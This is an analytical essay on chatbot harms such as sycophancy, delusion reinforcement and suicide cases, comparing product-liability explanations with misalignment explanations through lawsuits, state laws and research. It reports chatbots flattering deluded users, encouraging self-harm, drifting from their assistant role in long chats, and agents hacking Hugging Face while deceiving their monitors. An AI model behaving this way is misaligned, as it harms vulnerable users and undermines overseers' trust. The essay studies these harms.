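But Russell was writing about feeds, which choose among things that other people have written. A feed can't answer a user's doubts or tell him that it loves him. Russell's example did not involve attachment to the algorithm, and the beliefs he worried about were political ones that a user would share with many others. The delusions in the chatbot cases are often private to one person, who builds them together with the chatbot. So Russell identified a mechanism that may well be part of the explanation, but he did not predict the harm.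 He also presented the effect as something already happening on social media, where it was hard to verify from outside, and did not estimate how likely it was to appear elsewhere.

His example also fits the tool framing. A supporter could describe the feed as a badly designed product whose owner chose the wrong measure of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Alan Musgrave that a fact is a novel prediction of a theory only if the best rival theory doesn't also imply it. By that standard, Russell's warning would give the agent framing no advantage over the tool framing even if it had described chatbots in detail.

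Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s, and others after him had warned much more specifically of attachment and delusion. They reasoned from what happens between a person and a program that talks, so their warnings don't count in favor of either framing.

### The argument that neither predicted the harms

The argument assumes that in these cases no user meant harm and no system was carrying out a plan. The strongest counterexample concerns the companies' intentions. The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to foster dependency, and in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, five of six companion apps often answered a goodbye with guilt or pressure. If a firm wanted such replies, a person supplied the purpose, and the case is one of a business exploiting its customers, which the tool framing has always covered. Nobody has established that any firm did,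 so the premise is plausible for users and chatbots but unsettled for companies.

The claim that the tool framing gave people no reason to expect these harms is too strong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had explained how a technology can do harm while working as designed, and *AI Snake Oil* had listed mental-health problems and addiction. The claim is true if "reason to expect" means a likelihood high enough to make a company or a regulator act, since none of these writers gave one.

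A similar claim about the agent framing is that it led people to watch for capable systems with plans and overlook chatbots that flatter users without one. Russell's feed is a counterexample, because it is neither capable nor scheming, and so is Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot. The claim does hold for the scenarios that got the most attention, such as Bostrom's. Someone who had read only those might reasonably have thought that a chatbot that could barely do arithmetic was too weak to be dangerous.

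The last step assumes that if the people who held a framing didn't foresee a harm, the framing didn't predict it. The history of physics provides a counterexample. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, implied the right shift, and by most accounts he hadn't designed the theory to fit it. Many philosophers therefore count the shift as a successful prediction, even though it was already known. Dellsén likewise counts a fact as predicted if no one designed the hypothesis to fit it, and considers this definition clearly better than one based on dates.

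Yudkowsky and Soares write that the chatbot cases look just like what their theory would lead one to expect, but the harms can't be derived from the theory without help from the cases. The theory claims that training gives an AI strange drives and leaves open which drives. They could appeal to Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, since their theory is older than the cases, even if their book isn't, and they did not invent it to explain flattery. However, any competent physicist who starts from Einstein's equations gets the same figure for Mercury, about 43 seconds of arc per century, and nobody can derive the chatbot harms in this way.

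Neither framing predicted that chatbots would harm users through flattery, because each could have explained the opposite behavior about as well as it now explains flattery. Suppose chatbots had instead been curt and suspicious, and some users had come to harm because a chatbot kept telling them their troubles were their own fault. Supporters of the agent framing could have said that an alien drive had made the chatbot indifferent to human beings, and supporters of the tool framing could have said that the company had shipped a defective product.

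So the last premise is false as a general rule, but the exception doesn't help these two framings. The conclusion holds in the sense that people working from the framings had allowed for harms of this kind, and had listed some in one book, but did not predict them. This doesn't show that either framing is wrong. Lakatos advised leniency towards young research programmes, which may take decades to make a successful prediction, and thought it honest to stay with a failing one as long as its supporters kept the record public.

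### What the best version of a framing can claim

Supporters of a framing often answer that their version of it did fit the cases. An agent-framing researcher might say that she had always worried about training on approval, whatever others wrote about superintelligence. She may be right about herself, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the framing as a whole gets less credit than she does.

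| Versions of the framing | Share | Likelihood they gave the harms | Share × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that took such harms seriously | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| All the others | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The framing as a whole | 1.0 | | 0.14 |

The share is the confidence a supporter should have placed in each group of versions before the cases. The harms had a likelihood of 0.14 under the framing as a whole, however well its best versions fit. If they also had a likelihood of 0.14 under the rival framing, relative confidence in the two should not change. If the framing were instead compared with an equally probable account that had given the harms 0.5 throughout, its chance of being the better one would fall from 50% to about 22% (0.14 / (0.14 + 0.5)).

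Within the framing, the cases raise the versions in which the harms were a serious concern from 20% of the total to 71% (0.10 divided by 0.14). People on both sides may feel vindicated because they are focusing on the version the cases favored. The philosopher John Worrall, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar point about theories with an adjustable part. If scientists use a result to set that part, the result supports the setting, provided there is independent evidence for the theory's core, but it doesn't support the core itself.

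The result depends heavily on what share of the framing's versions had taken the harms seriously, which nobody can measure. If half had, the framing would have given the harms a likelihood of 0.275, about twice as high. Memory is a poor guide to the share, because after the event people recall the warnings that came true. Texts from before October 2024 are a better guide. They suggest a small share for both framings, although the most-read books and papers may under-represent what researchers were saying to one another.

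A framing that failed to predict the first cases can still predict later ones better. With the shares updated to 71% and 29%, the same calculation gives a new harm of this kind a likelihood of about 0.37. That figure would count as a prediction only if supporters committed to it in advance, for example by stating, before anyone tests the next model, how often it will confirm users' delusions.

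## The harms explained as a defective or misused product

Supporters of the tool framing did not predict these harms, but they can now explain them in three ways, all of which lawyers are arguing in court. The user may have misused the chatbot, the company may have sold a defective one, or the company may have misled the public about its product so that people would keep using it. Each explanation traces the harm to something a person or a firm did, so none depends on whether a chatbot can want anything.

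### The user misused it

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' suit on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which it said bar people under 18, forbid messages about suicide or self-harm, and warn that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk".

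Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, because he might have died without a chatbot, but they don't show that he misused it. The terms of use are relevant to blame, but a ban on messages about suicide is an odd rule to hold against a suicidal boy, since the people most likely to break it are the ones who most need protection. OpenAI had also expected such messages, since ChatGPT had referrals ready for them.

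The referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard worked repeatedly and that the software repeatedly recognised the danger while the conversation went on. According to the Raines' complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's. A referral to a suicide hotline probably contains the word, so perhaps 100 of the 1,275 mentions were referrals, which would leave more than 1,100 others. Neither count shows what the messages that were not referrals said.

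Three months before OpenAI raised the misuse defence, the complaint had called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". This allegation counters the defence because misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only when the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Carmakers, for example, have to allow for crashes even though cars are not meant to crash.

Misuse also explains too few of the cases. Several plaintiffs were adults, so the age rule does not apply to them, and their lawyers say their clients began with ordinary requests. These cases would count as misuse only if believing a chatbot were a way of misusing it.

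### The company sold a defective product

Product law recognises several kinds of defect. A bottle with a cracked neck has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from the bottle the company meant to make. A ladder that tips over because its feet are too close together has a design defect, which every ladder of that model shares. A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn of a danger that buyers would not notice. According to Darrow's *Character AI Lawsuit*, Megan Garcia's product claims against Character.AI alleged a design defect and a failure to warn of the risks to minors' mental health.

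A company that sells a defective product usually has to pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company took reasonable care. This rule, strict liability, does not normally cover services, so Garcia's case depended partly on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts have mostly held that software is not a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), two lawyers, describe this as the prevailing theory, and Character.AI relied on it in asking Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case.

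On 21 May 2025 Conway let the product claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia had complained about both the content, including sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, and the design, which lacked age checks and reporting tools. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

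Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, and Conway found that sufficient at this stage for the failure-to-warn claim. She dismissed the claim that Character.AI had intentionally inflicted emotional distress because she did not consider its conduct outrageous.

Conway allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' First Amendment rights in its defence but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. A legal commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the output is speech, and that a final ruling that it isn't would deter companies from developing generative AI if other courts followed it.

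In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman rejects the distinction between design and content. He argues that how an app works is part of what its maker expresses, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He cites an Illinois case in which the court dismissed a similar complaint about the game platform Roblox, reasoning that "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging. He adds that a missing age check can't be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one. That last argument became weaker in June 2025, about a month after Conway's ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

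Goldman's broader objection applies to some features more than others. An engineer could add an age check, a time limit or a switch for memory without reading any of the chatbot's messages. Sycophancy, by contrast, shows up only in the words, but as a pattern across millions of replies, which the company can strengthen or weaken in training. Conway didn't have to decide whether such a pattern counts as design, and the case settled before any court reviewed her reasoning. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reads the ruling broadly enough to include "reinforcement loops", which might cover sycophancy.

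### The company misled people to keep them engaged

State governments have mostly taken a different route, one they had already used against social media companies. In 2023 dozens of states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children. Meta settled in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, though Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* gives the maximum as $17.1 billion.

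On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn people about the risks of self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and behavioural addiction (State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Florida wants the court to declare the sale and promotion of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public at large. It also wants OpenAI barred from calling ChatGPT safe, and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the case continues.

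On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. Laws like those the states are suing under generally allow a state to seek court orders and a penalty for each violation.

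Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for at least $2.035 billion. It alleges that OpenAI "deliberately engineered ChatGPT with features designed to hook users" and quotes Altman's remark that people rely on ChatGPT too much. The state calculated the sum from the number of children in Oregon who use ChatGPT or have access to it, according to a local report cited by Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The figure therefore does not measure how many children were harmed.

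OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and said it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure is a weak answer to the charge of fostering dependency, because it would have included Adam Raine, who started by using ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry.

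Deception is easier to prove than a product defect. A state can usually win by showing that a company's claims were misleading, without showing that a chatbot caused any particular death. It can also target the company's advertising instead of the chatbot's output, which makes the free-speech defence harder to use. But while deception may explain why parents let their children use ChatGPT, it doesn't explain why ChatGPT agreed with a deluded man. To explain that, the states rely on the claim that OpenAI designed for engagement, and the public evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI has said that it looks at usage when testing new versions, but it hasn't published how much weight it gives usage.

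Social media is a useful comparison for the business model, but less so for the harm. Meta's feeds mostly show what other people have posted, and Section 230, a federal law from 1996, shields online services from most liability for other people's posts. A chatbot company has a much weaker claim to that shield because its own system writes the replies. Some lawmakers want to remove any doubt, and an Illinois bill would rule out a Section 230 defence and treat foreseeable harm from a companion product's defective "design, training, or architecture" as a product defect.

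### What the new laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and every three hours while it continues. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but injured users can't sue under this law (National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*).

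California's first law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), does let them sue, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It requires companies to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to show a break reminder at least every three hours to users they know are minors. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations. The definition depends on what the software can do, not on how the company markets it, so it might cover ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether general-purpose chatbots fall under it.

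Periodic reminders seem poorly suited to the harms. Many dependent users know they are talking to software, including the Replika user who worried about leaving her companion alone. OpenAI's figures suggest that reminders every three hours would reach fewer than 2% of its teenage users.

The second California law goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's public support (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026)). Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Default settings for children must turn off memory between conversations, with some exceptions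 from the age of 16, and limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Companies must also assess risks before release and submit to independent audits. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional violation.

Adam's Law also regulates how a chatbot behaves towards a child. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it from using disproportionate flattery, claiming to be conscious, simulating romance, encouraging emotional reliance, or discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult. These behaviors closely match the families' complaints. But a rule against excessive praise restricts words, so a company could challenge it with the free-speech argument that Conway left undecided. Adults also benefit only if a company protects everyone instead of checking ages.

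The "reasonable measures" requirement is a concession to how the technology works. On the day he signed Senate Bill 243, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm (Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026)). No developer can honestly guarantee that, because a model's behaviour is learned.

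Another California law, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that the AI was not the cause, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else shares the fault. These defences include OpenAI's main arguments in the Raine case. The law does not settle whether an AI can act autonomously.

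### The defect argument, premise by premise

Of the three explanations, defect fits the most cases. The argument runs as follows:

1. A chatbot is a product, at least where a complaint concerns its design.
2. The company made choices that left the chatbot dangerous to some of its users.
3. The company could have foreseen the danger.
4. A safer design was available at a reasonable cost.
5. The safer design would have prevented the harm or made it less severe.

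If all five hold, a defective product harmed the user, and the tool framing alone seems to explain the harm.

Conway's ruling supports the first premise, though only provisionally. The second is plausible for features such as memory and missing age checks, because someone at the company decided on them. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because OpenAI didn't want the flattery that its April 2025 update produced. It resembles a manufacturing defect, in which the product departs from its maker's plan, but such defects usually affect only some units, and this fault was in the model that every customer used. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI is still responsible because it chose the training and released the result.

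#### What is the safer design?

Many American courts require an injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California courts do not always require this. They can also find a product defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its design caused the injury and the company can't show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The consumer test fits the Raines' case, since few parents expect a homework helper to discuss suicide with their son. It fits Ms. A's case less well, because she urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy".

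Where the plaintiffs need an alternative design, the easiest ones to identify are outside the model, such as time limits and age checks. Changes to the model itself are harder to propose. An engineer can add a guard to a table saw without changing the rest of the saw, but retraining a chatbot to agree less may also change how it responds to grief, fiction or a medical question, and nobody can list the side effects in advance.

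An older version might serve as the alternative design, since it had already been released. In Moore and colleagues' replays of real conversations, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions about half as often as GPT-4o, which replaced it in ChatGPT, but it also discouraged self-harm about half as often. The older model would therefore have been safer for a plaintiff whose delusions the chatbot endorsed, but worse for one whose self-harm it failed to discourage.

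Even a clearly safer model may not satisfy the last premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot endorses 30% of a user's delusional messages and a safer one endorses 10%. If the user sends ten such messages and each reply is independent, the chance of at least one endorsement falls only from 97% to 65%. The expected number of endorsements falls from three to one, which would probably help, but a court would have to decide whether the safer model would have saved this particular person. Real replies aren't independent, because a chatbot's earlier replies shape its later ones, so a model that declines to endorse the first delusional message may do better over a whole conversation than these figures suggest.

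#### Does foreseeability make misuse irrelevant?

A company can't use misuse as a complete defence if it should have foreseen the misuse, but the user's conduct can still matter. A jury can find that a company should have expected teenagers to get round a safeguard and still assign part of the fault to someone else, which usually reduces the damages. Even if a jury found the misuse foreseeable, OpenAI could still win on causation if the jury decided that Adam would have died anyway.

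The evidence that OpenAI foresaw the general danger is fairly strong. The company built crisis referrals into ChatGPT and ran a system that flagged messages about self-harm. Levy reports that the company says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. Oregon alleges that until August 2026 a child over 13 could sign up without anyone confirming that permission. The rule was poor protection if nobody checked it, but it suggests that OpenAI knew younger people would use ChatGPT.

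Foreseeing a danger in general is easier than foreseeing how it will arise. OpenAI plainly expected some users to mention suicide, but it is less clear whether it expected months of agreeable conversation to weaken its safeguards. The answer is probably in its internal documents from before August 2025, when it publicly acknowledged the problem.

#### Is a product that adapts to one person's illness still a tool?

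Many tools, such as hearing aids, adapt to their users and are still considered tools. A chatbot's model stays fixed while people use it, and only the text it receives changes. On this view, Adam Raine and someone who asked for a recipe used the same product with different inputs.

The difficulty is that a chatbot may behave quite differently after three months with a user than it did when the company tested it before release. Medicine offers the closest precedent, because a drug that is safe for most people can be dangerous to someone with a particular illness. Regulators handle this with dose limits, warnings and monitoring after a drug goes on sale, and Adam's Law borrows some of these ideas. But a drug's composition doesn't change in response to what the patient says, whereas a chatbot may expand on a conspiracy that the user has only hinted at. The user's symptoms can therefore help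 determine how much harmful content they receive.

This weakens the tool framing as an explanation, though not its claim that people can control AI, since the company can still alter or withdraw the product. If we know that a hammer is a tool and what its user wants, we can predict most of what will happen next, but we can predict very little from knowing the same about ChatGPT and a boy who asks whether Stoicism is a cult.

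A court's verdict would not settle whether a chatbot is a tool, either. The owner of a dog that bites a visitor often has to pay, but that does not make the dog a tool. Liability shows who should bear the cost, and Assembly Bill 316 is written to assign it regardless of what the AI is.

The word "defect" can also be applied too broadly. If every reply that harms someone proves a defect, no chatbot harm could count against the explanation. To avoid this, its supporters have to identify the defect by something other than the harm, such as frequent agreement with false beliefs in tests done before anyone was hurt.

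### Product claims in the language of agency

People bringing these product cases often describe ChatGPT as if it were a person. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused it of "pretending to be their fake friend". The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, written by consultants to the Raines' lawyers, describes a homework helper that became "a suicide coach". Maria Raine has said that a chatbot "coached" her son. The eight states contend that chatbots pretend to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people.

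Coaching someone involves wanting him to succeed, and pretending involves intending to deceive, but the product claims don't require the chatbot to have wants or intentions. A complaint could replace "ChatGPT coached him" with "the product repeatedly returned replies that encouraged him and gave him dangerous information" without weakening the defect claim, though the new wording would probably move a jury less. Most of the agency language is therefore unnecessary to these claims, and it can distract from the company's choices by making the chatbot sound like the villain.

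"Fake friend" is harder to paraphrase. The friend is fake because the product imitates affection, which is a design choice. But the harm depends on the user responding to the product as a friend, and a description of the product alone omits that response.

Character.AI's lawyers wanted its software to be too intangible to count as a product, yet expressive enough for its output to count as speech. Goldman noticed that the company avoided saying who the speaker was. Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights, which Goldman dismisses as an answer to a claim nobody had made.

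States now apply the legal theories they use against chatbots to AI that they describe as acting on its own. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, calling OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The state alleges that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive those monitoring them. Public nuisance and deception claims can therefore cover both a flattering chatbot and a scheming agent, so a state's victory on either theory would not show that the tool framing explains the harm correctly.

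### What the product explanation predicts

If the harms come from defective design, products with different features should harm similar users at different rates, and changing a feature should change the rate. Harm should also fall as regulation and liability make dangerous designs more expensive.

Companies are evidently already changing their designs under legal pressure. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats a year after Garcia sued, and OpenAI announced new handling of sensitive conversations a week after the Raines did. It is unknown whether fewer people come to harm as a result. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Oregon's complaint cites tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no resources in 25% of more than 200 cases that called for a crisis response. Without the same tests on the earlier version, that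 figure can't show whether the redesign helped.

Adam's Law offers a better test because it requires companies to change default settings for children in California from July 2027. Researchers could compare hospital admissions for self-harm among teenagers in California and in states without such a law, before and after the change. The comparison would fail if companies made the same changes across the country, which is often cheaper than maintaining two versions. Researchers would also learn little about deaths, which are too rare for them to detect a small change.

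The reports that Senate Bill 243 requires from July 2027 will be of limited use. Companies must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but the law limits the reports to listed items, and the number of users isn't one of them. A rise in referrals could mean better detection, more users or more people in crisis.

The product explanation predicts that controls outside the model, such as time limits, age checks and memory that is off by default, should reduce harm even if the model is as agreeable as before. Better training should reduce harm on almost any account of what went wrong, so its success would not separate the product explanation from others. If the outside controls do little and only retraining helps, the fault lies in what the model has learned to do, and comparing it to a ladder or a table saw would tell us little about how to fix it. Mathias Habib's case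 already raises doubts about the tool framing on this point. By his father's account he had only a few conversations with ChatGPT, and a limit of two hours a day might never have interrupted them.

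## The harms explained as misalignment

If a time limit would not have protected Mathias Habib, and only a differently trained model would have, then the fault lay in what the model had learned. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the delusion cases this way. They agree with the families that the chatbots behaved badly, but they focus less on the products than on the method companies use to build all their models.

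### The argument

In August 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that training has given the models drives that only partly match what their makers intended. A user who asks ChatGPT or Claude whether it is wrong to push someone towards psychosis will get a clear yes and sensible advice on how to avoid it. Yet in long conversations chatbots have told people who were losing touch with reality that they were brilliant. The companies did not want this. OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's instructions, changed its training and was heavily criticised in the press, but the flattery continued for months.

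Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a model to an imaginary man called John. John agrees that flattering a person on the edge of psychosis makes things worse, but he tells friends in that state that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares would not give John great power, even if he is helpful to everyone else and even if these friends would have broken down without him.

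The comparison answers one common objection. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* says the press coverage has the hallmarks of a moral panic, given that ChatGPT had about 122 million daily users. The objection would matter a great deal to a court, but it doesn't affect this argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares are judging what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to the reader. They also claim that chatbots have made healthy people psychotic. There is little evidence for that, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

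They also limit the argument. They see no consistent strategy behind the replies, expect companies to reduce the problem with patches, and would not be surprised if companies mostly solved it. But they doubt that a company's training can reach the source of the problem, and they expect that source to matter far more in a superintelligence than in a chatbot.

### Whether the model still knows better

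John is a hypocrite because he remembers what he said about flattery while he is flattering his friend. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a chatbot may differ from him in this respect. They write that ChatGPT may know how to treat a psychotic person when someone asks, but have trouble getting at that knowledge "when it's six hours deep in a conversation".

The case of Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits, suggests that a chatbot's answer at the start of a conversation is a poor guide to its later behaviour. Brooks escaped his delusion partly by describing it to a second chatbot, which quickly recognised the first one's claims as baseless. When journalists at *The New York Times* then tried a long conversation with the second chatbot, it began to behave like the first. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports a similar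 pattern when a user keeps pressing a harmful request, although the study did not isolate length as the cause. The effect of length also varies between models. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 became less accurate and less willing to admit ignorance as misleading conversations went on, while Phi-4 became more accurate.

The answer about ethics may mean little. *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want* warns that users can lead a model to a conclusion without noticing, and asking whether it is wrong to feed a delusion makes yes the likely answer.

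Other evidence suggests that models still have the knowledge during the harmful conversation. When Aquilina and colleagues asked models to rate a simulated user's distress, the models rated it about equally whether or not the user was deluded. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model. They had three openly available models play 275 characters and recorded the internal numbers each model produced while answering the same questions. In these numbers, the characters differed most along a scale with ghosts and bards at one end and analysts and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary helpful manner was close to the consultants, so the researchers could measure how far any reply had moved from it.

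They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed in character as assistants when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted from that role in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one example, a user who believed he was developing a theory of AI sentience mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen 3 had hedged at first, but now it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

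The drift was reversible. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Practical questions moved a model back. Qwen had been answering every unethical request while playing an insider-trading broker, but after a run of how-to questions it refused the next such request about half the time.

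So the model probably still has its knowledge, since enough ordinary questions can bring back the character that uses it. But fifteen turns is much less than six hours, and none of the three models was among the most capable available. Mehta and colleagues, who analyzed real chat logs, also give more weight to a chatbot's own earlier replies than this experiment does.

If Lu and colleagues are right, the comparison with John is also misleading because John has one set of opinions, while a language model can continue a conversation in many voices. It may answer a question about ethics in one voice and talk to a sleepless user at night in another.

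### Continuing the user's story

A model learns to continue text before it learns to be an assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the view that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from the text it was trained on and from examples of how assistants behave. On this view, a user who writes as someone who has discovered a hidden truth has begun a story, and the model continues it by playing a character that fits, such as a machine that has just become conscious.

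Two cases in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fit this explanation well. In one, a fund manager posted ChatGPT's replies online, apparently as evidence of a secret conspiracy. The replies closely resembled entries on a collaborative science fiction website. In the other, a bot built on Meta's Llama 3.1 encouraged members of a group chat who thought they were cosmic deities, and resisted attempts to talk them out of it. According to the account that Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce, whoever set the bot up had instructed it to blur the line between reality and fiction. The bot did roughly what it was told, so it is poor evidence of drives that nobody intended.

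Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that a model playing a sea captain does not become one, so a model playing a friendly assistant need not actually be friendly. By the same reasoning, a model playing an awakened god need not want disciples.

Role-play does not excuse the model, though. An actor should stop if he sees that someone in the audience has taken the play for real and is about to get hurt. Developers want their models to stop too, so a model that reliably continues has a disposition they did not intend. But that disposition seems more like a readiness to follow the user's lead than a drive to cause delusions. A drive to cause delusions should show up even with users who say nothing odd, and in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, simulated healthy users received fewer concerning replies than those with psychosis or mania.

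### Training that worked on the wrong thing

A company may want its users to be better off, but it has to train its model on something it can measure, such as their approval. This can fail because people sometimes approve of things that hurt them. It can also fail because training gives the model a drive that differs from what was measured and merely happened to score well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this second failure when they write that "you don't get what you train for".

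Flattery looks more like the result of training on a bad measure. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval, it learned to give those users what they rewarded. In that sense the training worked, and the result has more in common with a slot machine or an endless social media feed than with the hypothetical AI that fills the world with paperclips. Some companies have even asked for unhealthy behaviour. xAI, for example, instructed one of its companion characters to be extremely jealous.

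The mystical talk in many of these conversations is harder to explain as the result of a bad measure. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model far from its assistant character often produced a mystical, theatrical style. They found a version of the same scale, which tracks distance from that character, in models not yet trained as assistants, so the tendency probably comes from the text the models learned from. OpenAI probably didn't ask raters to reward claims of cosmic awakening, but some ChatGPT users who enjoyed such replies may have pressed the thumbs-up button, so bad measurement could still be part of the cause.

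Both kinds of failure count as misalignment, because the model ends up disposed to do something its developers did not intend. A better measure would fix the first kind, but the second might persist even with a perfect one. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution depends on the second kind being common, and flattery is only weak evidence that it is.

They also treat the months of continuing flattery as a sign that OpenAI could not stop it. OpenAI acted within days of the April 2025 update but kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for months afterwards. Reducing flattery can make users less satisfied, so the flattery may have continued because OpenAI was reluctant to lose customers, rather than because it did not know how to fix the model.

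Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the word "alien". They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They argue that the behaviours on Yudkowsky and Soares's list of worrying cases, including flattery and the encouragement of delusions, are all recognisably human and rare. They add that the theory explains such cases only after they happen.

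Barnett and colleagues are right that flatterers and cult leaders are familiar human types. But a human flatterer usually wants money or favours, and many would be frightened if a friend stopped sleeping and started talking about a mission. The chatbot gets nothing from the user and may carry on regardless. Even if the behaviour is entirely human, that is not very reassuring, since people would not want a human who behaved like John in charge of anything either. Barnett and colleagues count sycophancy among the most plausible future risks from AI because it already has precedents.

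### What differences between models show

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes* discusses a test that an AI safety researcher ran in August 2025. The researcher had xAI's Grok 4 play nine people whose symptoms grew worse over 12 messages, then had it grade the replies of eleven models. One character was a recently divorced data analyst who began by asking about prime numbers and ended by selling her house to pay for videos about her discovery.

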